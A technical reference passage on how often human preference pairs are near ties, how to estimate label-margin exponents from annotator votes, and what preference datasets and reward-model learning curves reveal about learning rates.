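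Two other datasets produce exactly the same distribution of splits with four votes per pair. In both, 20% of pairs split 2–2, 40% split 3–1 and 40% are unanimous. In the first dataset, label margins are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2, with no exact ties, α = 1 and a ceiling of 75%. In the second, 44.4% of pairs are exact ties, the rest have a label margin of 0.387, and the ceiling is 71.5%. Adding a fifth vote per pair doesn't distinguish the datasets either.

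With more votes per pair, fewer exact ties can go undetected in this way. If margins are in fact uniform, the largest share of exact ties that would produce the same votes is 67% with two or three votes per pair, 44% with four or five, 28% with eight, 12% with 25 and 3% with 100. These are the midpoint weights in classical numerical integration rules, Simpson's rule for the first figure and Gauss–Legendre rules for the rest. The maximum share falls roughly as 3/k for k votes per pair, so bringing it below 1% takes about 310 votes on every pair.

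#### Estimating the whole distribution

Statisticians know this problem from psychological testing. In the 1960s, F. M. Lord wanted to learn how the probability of a correct answer varied across a large group of people who had each taken a short test. For preferences, each pair corresponds to a person and each vote to a test question.

The obvious method is to treat each pair's vote share as its η. The usual measure of error is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the η values must shift to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. For raw vote shares, this error is of order 1/√k, even with unlimited pairs. Tian and colleagues reduce it to order 1/k, given enough pairs, by finding a distribution whose moments match those estimated from the votes. They also prove that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4k), because two distributions can agree on their first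 k moments and still be at least 1/(2k) apart.

Their guarantee needs an enormous number of pairs when k is large, because its sampling-error term grows as 3^k. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that choosing the distribution under which the observed votes are most probable avoids this problem. With N pairs, the error of this method is of order 1/k while k is below a constant times log N, and of order 1/√(k·log N) for larger k. They prove the second rate for k up to about N^(2/9) and conjecture that it holds up to about N^(2/3). With 10,000 pairs, these limits are about 8 and 460 votes per pair, and the second rate, ignoring constants, gives about a third of the error of raw vote shares. They also note that many distributions can fit the votes equally well, so the one a program returns may not be the true one.

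A small Wasserstein error doesn't guarantee an accurate count of near ties. With 25 votes per pair, the lower limit on the error, 1/(4k), is 0.01. An error that size could mean that a tenth of all pairs are off by 0.1, which is enough to turn an exact tie into a 60/40 preference.

These are worst cases, and real distributions can be easier to estimate. Tian and colleagues tested their method on the distribution of late-departure probabilities across 25,156 flights, treating the distribution computed from at least 50 records per flight as the truth. Their estimate from only six or ten records per flight closely matched it. This is encouraging for estimating a distribution's broad shape, but a Tsybakov exponent depends on the distribution's behaviour in a narrow region around 1/2.

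Confidence intervals show how much uncertainty remains without assumptions about the shape. Basu, Brill and Yekutieli (2023), in *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples*, work through a case in which η follows a bell-like distribution between 0 and 1, called Beta(2,2). As preference data, it would have an accuracy ceiling of about 69%, and 30% of pairs would have a label margin below 0.1. In this distribution, 40% of the η values lie below 0.433. The researchers ask how far above 0.433 their confidence interval for this point must extend if the number of pairs is unlimited:

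| Votes per pair | Lowest possible upper end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 |
| 20 | 0.607 |
| 200 | 0.511 |
| 1,000 | 0.473 |

With 20 votes, the interval runs from a clear preference for the second response to a 60/40 preference for the first. The limits apply to Basu and colleagues' method and leave open whether another method could give shorter intervals without assuming a shape.

Averages are easier to estimate than shares below a cut-off. Xie (2026) proves a related result for measurements with normally distributed noise in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*. If one uses the whole dataset to estimate the range in which an item's true value probably lies, the ends of that range can converge only at a logarithmic rate, but estimates of the value's mean avoid this problem. If an error falls as 1/log N, halving it requires squaring the number of items. The intervals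 in Xie's simulations still came close to their intended coverage, so such estimates can be useful despite the slow rate.

### The resolution limit

With k votes on a single pair, the vote share has a standard error of about 1/(2√k) when η is near 1/2. That is 0.25 for four votes, 0.1 for 25 and 0.05 for 100. Label margins smaller than the standard error are hard to distinguish from ties. Few datasets have even 25 votes per pair. One exception, Infinity-Chat, has 25 independent annotations per example. It is a collection of open-ended questions to chatbots, described in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025).

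Counting close votes is a poor way to count near ties. With 25 votes per pair, 23% of exact ties have a vote share more than 0.1 away from 1/2, and 19% of pairs with η = 0.7 have a vote share within 0.1 of 1/2. Sampling noise also distorts estimates of the margin exponent α. Below the resolution limit, chance spreads vote shares almost evenly around 1/2, so the fraction of pairs with close votes falls roughly in proportion to the threshold, until the threshold is small enough for the whole-number steps in vote counts to matter. This happens whatever the true distribution of margins, so α can appear to be 1 in raw vote shares even when no pair has a label margin below 0.1.

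Determining which response the majority prefers takes many more votes than reaching the resolution limit, which is only one standard error. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the standard formula for the number of votes needed to detect a margin δ at the 5% significance level with 90% power. It is about 2.63/δ², or 263 votes for a margin of 0.1 and about 1,050 for 0.05. Lee applies the formula to win rates between two models, which average over many prompts. A close contest between models is not evidence of near ties, because each model can win half the time even when annotators are unanimous on every pair of responses.

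#### Which margins matter for learning

How fine a resolution a study needs depends on how much data the reward model has. Earlier, in the worst case for a class of VC dimension d, the order of a pair remained uncertain when its label margin was below about (d/n)^(1/(2+α)). In a correct linear Bradley–Terry model with d weights, the corresponding margin was about √(d/n). Setting the resolution limit equal to these margins gives the number of votes per pair, here for α = 1 and ignoring constants:

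| Labels per parameter, n/d | Critical margin, general class | Votes per pair | Critical margin, linear model | Votes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 5 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 116 | 0.01 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.001 | 250,000 |

When a reward model has few training labels per parameter, near ties at very small thresholds hardly matter, so a modest number of votes per pair covers the relevant range. As the training set grows, the critical margin shrinks, and measuring how many pairs fall below it soon becomes impractical. A feasible study can therefore estimate how fast the share of near ties falls over a stated range, but it cannot establish α in the strict sense, as a bound that holds for every threshold above 0.

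### Why stated strength is not a vote share

Many datasets record how strongly annotators prefer a response. But a pair is a near tie when annotators are split almost evenly, however strong their preferences are. If two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, everyone may call the other "slightly better", and η is then close to 1. When opposed groups each report a strong preference, η can be 1/2.

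Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how well the stated strength of a preference predicts agreement between annotators in HelpSteer3, a public dataset with a scale from slightly to much better. For each pair, they set aside each annotator's judgment in turn, kept the cases where all the other annotators preferred the same response, and checked whether the annotator they had set aside preferred it too.

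| Average strength stated by the others (1 to 3) | Votes tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Annotators agree more often when the stated preference is stronger, so the strength labels carry information about order. But even in the weakest category, they agree far more often than chance. This is partly because the pairs were selected for agreement between two annotators. If η were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, two annotators would agree on 67% of pairs, but a third would side with them on 75% of the pairs where they agreed. The complete absence of dissent among 3,929 votes is also suspicious. It would be guaranteed if the publishers had removed pairs with widely spread judgments, as they did for HelpSteer2-Preference. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the test does not show that strength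 labels are calibrated as probabilities or evenly spaced.

Calibrating a strength scale requires many forced-choice votes from fresh annotators on a sample of pairs at each level. The average η at each level is not enough. If 65% of fresh votes favor the response that one annotator called slightly better, every such pair could have η = 0.65, or 30% of the pairs could be unanimous and 70% could be exact ties.

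One could instead model the strength categories directly. In the ordinal model that Khorasani and colleagues describe, each annotator perceives the reward gap plus some noise, and fixed boundaries on that scale separate "slightly better" from "better". Each answer gives more information than a plain choice. This gain depends on annotators using the same boundaries for every prompt, because boundaries that move freely between prompts can be mistaken for differences in noise.

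#### Tie buttons

A tie option also changes what the votes measure. Suppose 60% of annotators declare a tie, 30% prefer response A and 10% prefer B. Discarding the ties gives A 75% of the remaining votes, a label margin of 0.25. Splitting them evenly gives A 60%, a margin of 0.1. If those annotators had been forced to choose, A's share could have been anything from 30% to 90%. Lee discards ties and describes this as a best case, because the remaining votes have the clearest direction. Discarding ties suits a power calculation, but when counting near ties it removes many of the votes that identify them.

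How often annotators use the tie button also depends on the instructions. A guideline that discourages ties makes them rarer without making anyone's preference clearer. To interpret a tie rate, one needs other annotators to judge a sample of the same pairs without the tie option.

#### Predicted reward gaps

A reward model predicts a preference probability for every pair, so near ties would be easy to count if these predictions equalled the true η. Training can stretch or shrink the predicted gaps, so the predictions need calibration first. Among pairs for which a calibrated model predicts 70%, about 70% of fresh labels favour the first response. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models match human ratings less well on responses that divide annotators, and accuracy on those responses matters most for counting near ties.

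Even a perfectly calibrated model can get the margins wrong. A model that predicts 70% for a group of pairs is calibrated whether all of them have η = 0.7 or half have 0.9 and half have 0.5. If the order of the responses is random, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is also calibrated, although its predictions make every pair look like a tie. A calibrated model that misses some of what annotators respond to therefore understates the average margin, while an overfitted model can exaggerate it.

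Two votes per pair are enough to estimate how much of the true average squared margin a model misses, but not to identify which pairs the shortfall comes from. If annotators agree 73% of the time, the true average squared margin is 0.115. A calibrated model whose predictions have an average squared margin of 0.06 therefore captures only about half of it.

### A study that could estimate the exponent

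A useful study would fix two thresholds in advance and compare the shares of pairs below them. The local exponent is the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the thresholds, so it is 1 if doubling the threshold doubles the share. A sensible rule is to collect 1/t² votes per pair, where t is the lower threshold, which makes the resolution limit half of t. With 25 votes per pair, the lower threshold can be as small as 0.2.

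The following two designs assume preferences like those in the second row of the first table, with normal reward gaps and 73% agreement:

| | Coarse study | Fine study |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.05 and 0.2 |
| Votes per pair | 100 | 400 |
| Pairs | 500 | 2,000 |
| Total votes | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| 95% interval for the local exponent, from the number of pairs alone | ±0.18 | ±0.11 |
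| Labels per parameter at which the lower threshold becomes critical (general class, α = 1) | 1,000 | 8,000 |

Noise in the votes would widen both intervals, but the coarse study could still distinguish an exponent of 1 from 1/2 or 2. It needs only about 1.6 times the 31,250 judgments in Infinity-Chat, while the fine study would be a major project.

Stopping early on clear pairs reduces the number of votes needed. If the fine study dropped every pair on which the first 20 votes split 18–2 or more unevenly, it would drop about 44% of pairs and need roughly 470,000 votes. It would lose fewer than 4% of the pairs with a label margin of at most 0.2. A larger reduction is unlikely. Lee and Valiant (2019), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, study the related task of estimating how many coins favour heads when every coin's bias is at least a fixed amount. They prove that choosing each flip based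 on earlier results reduces the number of flips by at most a logarithmic factor.

The analysis should fit a distribution of η to the votes rather than count raw vote shares. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) provides suitable intervals for averages over a hidden distribution, such as the share below a threshold. These intervals allow for the largest bias that any distribution in a chosen class could cause. A class that includes only smooth distributions rules out a cluster of exact ties, so the researchers should also report results for a class that allows one.

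Votes on the same pair must be independent draws from the annotator pool. If they share a source of error, such as a fixed presentation order or one day's recruits, the vote share no longer converges to η. By Lee's formula for correlated votes, a correlation of 0.01 leaves a standard error of about 0.05 in the vote share however many people vote. Even with a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough to detect a margin of 0.05 with the intended power. Lee found almost no such correlation in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, but prompts there rarely repeat, so this is weak evidence about hundreds of votes on one pair. A study can randomise the presentation order for every vote and collect the votes in separate waves. If the vote shares differ between waves by more than chance would explain, the votes are not independent.

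The pairs should be a random sample from the population whose error rate matters, without filtering for quality or agreement. They should also come from many prompts, because a sample with many pairs from only a few prompts would reflect those prompts more than the dataset. Having some annotators judge the same pairs again after a delay would help distinguish guesses from firm but opposed tastes.

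## Measured ties, preference strengths and repeated votes

A direct measurement of label margins would take about 100 independent votes on each of several hundred randomly chosen pairs. The datasets in this section fall short of that, but they offer three substitutes: a smaller number of votes per pair, annotators' own statements of how strongly they prefer a response, and win rates between whole models. (Calculations below that name no source are derivations made for this reference from the published counts.)

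### Twenty-five votes per pair

Infinity-Chat has the most votes per pair among the text datasets here. Jiang and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts, chose 10 pairs of responses to each, and collected 25 judgments on every pair, or 12,500 in all. Annotators could state a strong or a weak preference, or call the two responses similar.

Jiang and colleagues summarise the judgments on each pair by their Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everyone picks the same option and highest when all options are equally popular. The entropies tend to be high, and on some pairs the annotators split almost evenly among all the options.

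Entropy is a poor measure of the label margin, because it also rises when annotators disagree only about strength. If half of them strongly prefer response A and half weakly prefer it, the entropy is 1 bit and the label margin is 0.5. The entropy is also 1 bit if half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, but then the pair is an exact tie. Only the maximum entropy determines the margin, because all options are then equally popular and both responses have equal support. The entropies therefore show that some of these pairs are near ties, but not how many.

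The votes themselves contain the missing information. To pick out contested pairs, Jiang and colleagues calculated

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties)/(all votes).

This equals 1/2 minus the observed label margin, with ties split evenly. Anyone with the votes could estimate a local exponent above a threshold of about 0.2 without collecting new labels. The standard error of a share near 30% would be about 2 percentage points if the 500 pairs were independent, and about 6 points if the ten pairs from each prompt were perfectly correlated.

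Such an estimate would apply to open-ended prompts, where near ties are probably more common than in mathematics or coding. A model's responses to the same open-ended prompt also tend to be similar. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 prompts and measured their similarity with sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a vector. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random across prompts. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Reward gaps are likely to be small when two responses express the same idea in slightly different words, although similar texts can still differ in quality, for instance if one contains an error.

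### Image pairs with 9 to 19 votes

*HPSv3* (2025) describes HPDv3, a large dataset of human choices between two images generated from the same prompt. In its main parts, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair. The researchers trained only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%. If this level is the winning image's share of the votes, only unanimous pairs qualify, because even 18 votes out of 19 is 94.7%.

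With nine annotators, a pair with η = 0.6 would pass this filter 1% of the time and a pair with η = 0.9 would pass 39% of the time. The filter removes nearly all near ties, along with many pairs on which people mostly agree. We therefore cannot tell from the resulting training set how common near ties were in the original sample. The number of pairs that failed the filter would be more useful for estimating this.

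The choice of annotators also favours agreement. Candidates had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. A candidate who agrees with the artists on 80% of pairs has a 63% chance of passing, and one who agrees on 60% has a 5% chance. The test therefore screens out careful people with different tastes as well as careless people.

### Ties and split votes in MultiPref

MultiPref has only four votes per pair but keeps the ties. A pool of 227 annotators judged its 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped pairs with a response longer than 1,024 tokens, which left 9,846. Ties make up 26.3% of the annotations on these pairs.

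Among annotations that are not ties, "slight" preferences outnumber "clear" ones. Kaufmann and colleagues do not give the exact split, but in one experiment they matched slight preferences with clear preferences from the same annotator, and 33.1% of the comparisons remained unmatched. Each match uses one preference of each kind, so the number of slight and clear preferences can differ by at most 33.1% of these comparisons. Slight preferences therefore make up between half and two thirds of the votes for a response. Of all annotations, about 26% are ties, 37% to 49% are slight preferences and 25% to 37% are clear ones.

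Ties and split votes together lower the accuracy ceiling. In their earlier analysis of MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found annotators on opposite sides on 39% of pairs. Each of these pairs has at least one vote out of four against the response that most people prefer, so at least 9.8% of all votes go against the majority. If the annotators who declared a tie had guessed at random instead, half of their votes, or another 13% of all votes, would also have gone against the majority. The accuracy ceiling for such forced choices is then at most about 77%, though it could be higher if people who declare ties still lean towards the majority's choice when they have to decide.

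Neither this limit nor the tie rate determines the share of near ties. For example, if 26% of annotators declare a tie on every pair and the rest all choose the same response, no pair is a near tie at a threshold of 0.1.

### Stated strength in the HelpSteer datasets

The two HelpSteer preference datasets record strength on a scale from slightly better to much better. Each pair has an overall label, which is zero if neither response comes out ahead. Khorasani and colleagues list the number of training pairs before and after removing those with a label of zero:

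| Dataset | Training pairs | Label of zero |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 8,677 | 1,911 (22.0%) |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 2,160 (5.6%) |

Annotators could not declare a tie in HelpSteer2-Preference, so the average of their three votes can round to zero only if each response received at least one vote. A label of zero therefore records a split vote, and the annotators may still have seen a difference. Pairs with this label are good candidates for near ties, but three votes also split on 48% of pairs with η = 0.8.

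Khorasani and colleagues give a rough distribution of preference strength in HelpSteer3. For 45% of the 7,165 votes in their main test, the other annotators' average strength was at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3. It was between 1.5 and 2.5 for 26% and at least 2.5 for 29%.

#### How the HelpSteer3 votes split

In that September 2026 test, agreement with the withheld vote was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest category than in the weakest (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). The difference was similar in a larger set of 57,566 votes, at 4.20 points.

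The published counts also show how the votes split. The test required the other annotators to agree, so a pair with three matching votes supplies three tests, while a pair with one dissenter supplies only the test that withholds the dissenter's vote. The 7,165 tests include 118 dissents, so 118 pairs had one dissenter. The remaining 7,047 tests came from 2,349 unanimous pairs, three from each.

Of the 2,559 pairs in the sample, 2,349 (92%) were unanimous and 118 (5%) had one dissenter. The other 92 supplied no tests because each had fewer than three votes or at least two votes on each side.

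If the votes on the pairs that supplied tests were random draws from the annotator pool, two annotators would agree 96.8% of the time. The accuracy ceiling would then be between 96.8% and 98.4%, and at most 7% of pairs could have a label margin below 0.1. These figures are hard to believe alongside a ceiling of at most about 77% for MultiPref. The 20-point gap is more likely due to selection of votes, which sharply raised measured agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference, than to clearer preferences.

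A further check by Khorasani and colleagues supports this explanation. They found that whenever a pair's overall label was nonzero, every individual vote matched its direction, so all 118 split pairs must have had a label of zero. Yet votes of 2 and 1 for one response and 1 for the other would average 0.67 and round to a label of 1, and the sample contains no such pair.

A rule that keeps only votes close to one another on the scale would produce this pattern, because a vote for the other response could be kept only if the majority had rated its choice slightly better. Agreement would then rise with stated strength even if the two were unrelated in the original votes. The test is therefore weak evidence that stated strength predicts label margins. Khorasani and colleagues limit their conclusion to pairs on which the remaining annotators agree.

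#### No exponent from strength alone

Even a complete distribution of stated strength would not determine α, because α also depends on how the label margin grows with strength. Suppose the share of pairs with strength at most s is proportional to s. Then α is 1 if the margin is proportional to strength, but 1/2 if the margin grows as the square of strength.

The HelpSteer datasets can't be used to detect cyclic majorities either. Excluding pairs with a label of zero, all but one of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2-Preference have a single pair of responses, as do 97% of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3. Only one prompt in the HelpSteer3 training set has comparisons that form a cycle.

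### Win rates between models

Pairs of models receive far more votes than pairs of responses. Lee calculated each model's share of the votes against another model and defined the margin as that share's distance from one half. He discarded all ties. His four datasets are Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models on their own prompts; MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed prompts; Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images; and BigCodeArena, where users can run the code the models write.

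| Dataset | Units compared | Minimum votes per unit | Margin of at most 0.10 | Median margin among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 model pairs | 200 | 6 (17.6%) | 0.072 |
| MT-Bench | 15 model pairs | not stated | 3 (20%) | 0.037 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 combinations of a prompt and two models | 10 | 710 (14.2%) | 0.045 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 model pairs | 10 | 27 (41%) | 0.049 |

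The small margins in Chatbot Arena are probably not an artifact of early voting. Lee compared the margins after the first 50 votes with the final ones and found a rank correlation of 0.93. Every model pair with an early margin below 0.10 was still close after 200 votes.

Ties are more common where margins are small. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all Chatbot Arena pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of at most 0.10. Across all pairs, the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. Discarding ties therefore inflates the smallest margins the most. When Lee counted each tie as half a vote for both models, the 10% quantile of the margins fell from 0.133 to 0.105, a 21% reduction, as expected with a tie rate of 21%.

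The 10% quantile of 0.133 conflicts with Lee's main results, where it is 0.082. If 17.6% of the pairs have margins of at most 0.10, the 10% quantile must also be at most 0.10. The calculation with ties probably used a different selection of model pairs, so it is better evidence for the relative reduction than for the quantile.

The BigCodeArena figure is also uncertain. Lee interprets the large share of close contests as a sign that code is hard to judge even when users can run it. But the share may also reflect his vote thresholds. He required 200 votes per model pair in Chatbot Arena and only 10 in BigCodeArena, and Chatbot Arena pairs with many votes tend to be the clearer contests. He also describes the dataset as covering 10 models, which can form only 45 different pairs, so either some pairs appear twice among the 66 or the data include more models.

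#### From model pairs to response pairs

Except in Pick-a-Pic, these margins are averages over many prompts, so two models can be closely matched overall whether all, some or none of their response pairs are near ties.

A one-sided contest is more informative. Let δ be the margin between two models. On average, η for the stronger model's response is 1/2 + δ, so always choosing the stronger model's response is correct with that probability. The accuracy ceiling on these pairs must therefore be at least 1/2 + δ. Since η is at most 1/2 + t on a near tie and at most 1 on any other pair,

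share of response pairs with a label margin of at most t ≤ (1/2 − δ)/(1/2 − t).

The median margin in Chatbot Arena is 0.321. For two models with that margin, the ceiling is at least 82%, and at most 45% of response pairs can have a label margin of 0.1 or less. If the margin between the models is 0.19, the limit on the share of such pairs rises to 78%, and below 0.1 the formula gives no limit. These figures apply to votes without ties.

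Calculating the actual label margins requires knowing how η varies between prompts. Lee reports a variance of 0.102 between prompts in Chatbot Arena and 0.066 in MT-Bench, and concludes that preferences are more consistent across prompts in MT-Bench. But in Chatbot Arena almost every prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models, so a model's win rate on a prompt is either 0 or 1. The variance of such win rates is 1/4 − δ², however much η varies between prompts. A variance of 0.102 therefore corresponds to a margin δ of about 0.38 and gives no further information about prompts.

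#### Pick-a-Pic and the effect of few votes

Pick-a-Pic comes closer to measuring individual pairs, because Lee grouped its votes by prompt as well as by pair of models. A group may still include votes on different images from the same two models. The groups are also a selected sample, since each needed at least ten votes.

With so few votes, chance has a large effect on the share of small observed margins. If each group has exactly 10 votes, an exact tie has a 66% chance of an observed margin of at most 0.10, and a pair with η = 0.8 has a 12% chance. If every group had a true margin of 0.29, about 14% would still have an observed margin that small. Lee's figure of 14.2% is therefore compatible with the Massart condition and no near ties.

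It is just as compatible with α = 1. If the true margins were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2, the expected share would be 27% with 10 votes per group, because three of the 11 possible results lie within 0.10 of an even split. With 13 votes it would be 14%, because only two of the 14 possible results do. The data do imply that at most about a third of the groups are exact ties, since an exact tie has at least a 42% chance of producing an observed margin within 0.10, whatever the number of votes.

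### Rough exponents

Lee's quantiles give a rough estimate of how quickly the share of close contests grows with the threshold. The slopes below use the same formula as the local exponent.

| Model pairs | 10% quantile | 25% quantile | 50% quantile | Slope from 10% to 25% | Slope from 25% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.082 | 0.190 | 0.321 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.047 | 0.187 | 0.285 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

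The slopes are imprecise because they depend on few model pairs. In Chatbot Arena, Lee's 95% interval for the 10% quantile runs from 0.057 to 0.186. The slope between the 10% and 50% quantiles is 1.2, but moving only the 10% quantile to the ends of its interval changes the slope to 0.9 or 2.9. The same calculation for MT-Bench gives slopes from 0.4 to 7.5.

The shares within 0.10 provide a second estimate of the slope. Half of the units with a margin of at most 0.10 have margins below their median, so the share doubles between the median and 0.10. This gives a slope of 2.1 for Chatbot Arena, 0.7 for MT-Bench, 0.8 to 0.9 for Pick-a-Pic and 0.8 to 1.0 for BigCodeArena. The last two are ranges because Lee's estimates of the votes needed imply slightly smaller medians than the ones he states. The Chatbot Arena slope depends on only six model pairs. In Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena, slopes near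 1 could come from sampling noise alone, because groups with only 10 votes have a standard error of about 0.16 near an even split, larger than the margins used for the slope.

Slopes at such large thresholds can differ from α even without sampling error. Under the Bradley–Terry model with normally distributed reward gaps, α is exactly 1, but the slope between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 is 0.7 if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, 1.1 if it is 2, and 1.3 if it is 4. Weak preferences flatten the slope because nearly all pairs lie below the upper threshold. The slope is steeper when preferences are strong because large gaps all give label margins close to 1/2.

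The Chatbot Arena slopes of 1.1 and 1.3 are therefore no evidence that α exceeds 1, even for model pairs. If differences in strength between models were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.26 in Bradley–Terry units, the median margin would match Lee's. That distribution would put 12% of pairs at margins below 0.082 and 28% below 0.190, which is close to the 10% and 25% he found, given a sample of 34 model pairs.

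The slopes may also reflect which models people chose to compare. Adding several new models of similar strength to a leaderboard would create many close contests, even if every annotator's preference between any two responses stayed the same.

In the table below, "any" means that the published figures are consistent with every value of α for individual response pairs, including the Massart case α = ∞.

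| Dataset | What annotators or researchers measured | Evidence on near ties | Compatible values of α | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat | 25 graded votes on each of 500 response pairs | Entropy leans high; some pairs split almost evenly | Any | Only open-ended prompts |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 votes per image pair | Almost none in the training set | Any | Filter for very high agreement |
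| MultiPref | Four votes per response pair | 26.3% of votes are ties; share of near-tied pairs unknown | Any | Few votes; people who declare ties may still have a leaning |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Rounded average of three selected votes | 22% of labels are zero | Any | Selection of similar votes |
| HelpSteer3 | Stated strength and direction | 5.6% of labels are zero | Any | Probable selection of similar votes |
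| Chatbot Arena | Win rates for 34 model pairs | 17.6% of model pairs within 0.10 | Any; slopes of about 0.9 to 2.9 for model pairs | Averages over prompts; clear contests attract more votes |
| MT-Bench | Win rates for 15 model pairs | 20% of model pairs within 0.10 | Any; slopes of about 0.4 to 7.5 for model pairs | Averages over prompts; very few model pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | Vote shares for a prompt and two models | 14.2% within 0.10 | Any | As few as 10 votes; ties discarded |
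| BigCodeArena | Win rates for 66 model pairs | 41% of model pairs within 0.10 | Any; slopes of about 0.8 to 1.0 for model pairs | Averages over prompts; as few as 10 votes |

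## Whether reward-model learning curves show slow or fast rates

The annotation data are compatible with almost any α, so the other place to look for a rate is a learning curve, which plots a reward model's accuracy against the number of pairs in its training set. (Calculations below that name no source are derivations made for this reference, not published results.)

### Predictions for accuracy

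If the excess pairwise error follows a power law with exponent p, then

accuracy after n pairs = ceiling − c·n^(−p).

Suppose the ceiling is 75% and a reward model reaches 65% with 10,000 pairs, which leaves an excess error of 10 points. Larger training sets should then give the following accuracies:

| Rate | 10,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs | 160,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−0.29) | 65.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% |
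| n^(−1/2) | 65.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| n^(−2/3) | 65.0% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| 1/n | 65.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

Three of these rows are compatible with α = 1. Their rates are n^(−0.29) in the earlier example of a smooth preference function of ten features, n^(−2/3) in the general guarantee for classes of finite VC dimension, and 1/n for a correct linear Bradley–Terry model. One therefore cannot infer α from even a perfectly measured curve without knowing which kind of model produced it.

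The differences in accuracy are small compared with ordinary test noise. At 40,000 training pairs, accuracy under the slow rate and accuracy under n^(−2/3) differ by one point, equal to the standard error on a test set of 2,000 labels. Making that gap two standard errors wide takes about 8,400 test labels, even if the ceiling and the starting accuracy are known exactly.

### The effect of an uncertain ceiling

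In practice the accuracies are known and the ceiling is not. If a model scores 65% with 10,000 pairs and 70% with 40,000, the exponent depends on the assumed ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| 72% | 0.90 |
| 73% | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 77% | 0.39 |
| 78% | 0.35 |

An error of two or three percentage points in the ceiling can make a slow rate look fast, or the reverse. Most datasets do not determine the ceiling that precisely. As calculated earlier, an agreement rate of 73% between two annotators is consistent with any ceiling from 73% to about 84%.

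With a third training size, the exponent can be estimated without knowing the ceiling. If the gap to the ceiling shrinks as n^(−p), then for n, 4n and 16n pairs, the first gain in accuracy divided by the second equals 4^p. In the first table this ratio is 2 for the slow rate, 2.5 for n^(−2/3) and 4 for 1/n. But if successive models disagree on a fifth of 10,000 test pairs, each gain has a standard error of about 0.45 points. For gains of 5 and 2.5 points, the fitted exponent is then 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.15 or more, which is too large to rule out 2/3.

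### Curves from forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent learning curves, for reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters trained on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The label favours the answer with more net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra upvote. Because this label combines the judgments of many voters, its noise differs from that of a label from a single randomly drawn annotator.

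On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy rose with both data and model size. On pairs where the preferred answer was longer, the models reached 82% very early and stayed there. On pairs where it was shorter, they started at 57% and improved roughly with the logarithm of the training set size. Under logarithmic growth, every fourfold increase in data adds the same number of points, so the ratio of successive gains is 1 and the fitted exponent is 0. Accuracy cannot grow like this forever, but over a limited range a power law with a small exponent looks much like logarithmic growth.

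Splitting the pairs by which answer won also changes the accuracy ceiling. If 70% of people prefer the longer answer in a pair, a perfect model picks that answer and gets every label favoring the shorter one wrong. The usual formula for the ceiling therefore does not apply to either group, and their separate curves cannot be converted into excess pairwise error.

Wang and colleagues mainly measured log loss on test sets from other sources. The loss fell as a power law on test sets where one response contained a deliberate flaw. On three sets of subjective preferences, including human votes from Chatbot Arena, more training data did not lower the loss at any model size.

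Label noise alone does not explain the flat Chatbot Arena curve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs scored 62.8% on the Chatbot Arena votes, but a 72-billion-parameter model later trained on a different preference collection scored 68.3%. Apart from sampling error, the highest achievable accuracy must be at least 68.3%, so the smaller model still had more than five points to gain. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Their models relied less on length as training went on, while some annotators reward longer answers. More StackExchange votes would not correct such a mismatch.

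The same paper reports results for 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, but these don't form a learning curve because each size is a different dataset (HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and the RLHFlow collection). Without forum training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%, 60.9% and 65.5% on the Chatbot Arena votes. The drop from 62.1% to 60.9% reflects the change of dataset as well as the amount of data.

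### Smaller curves

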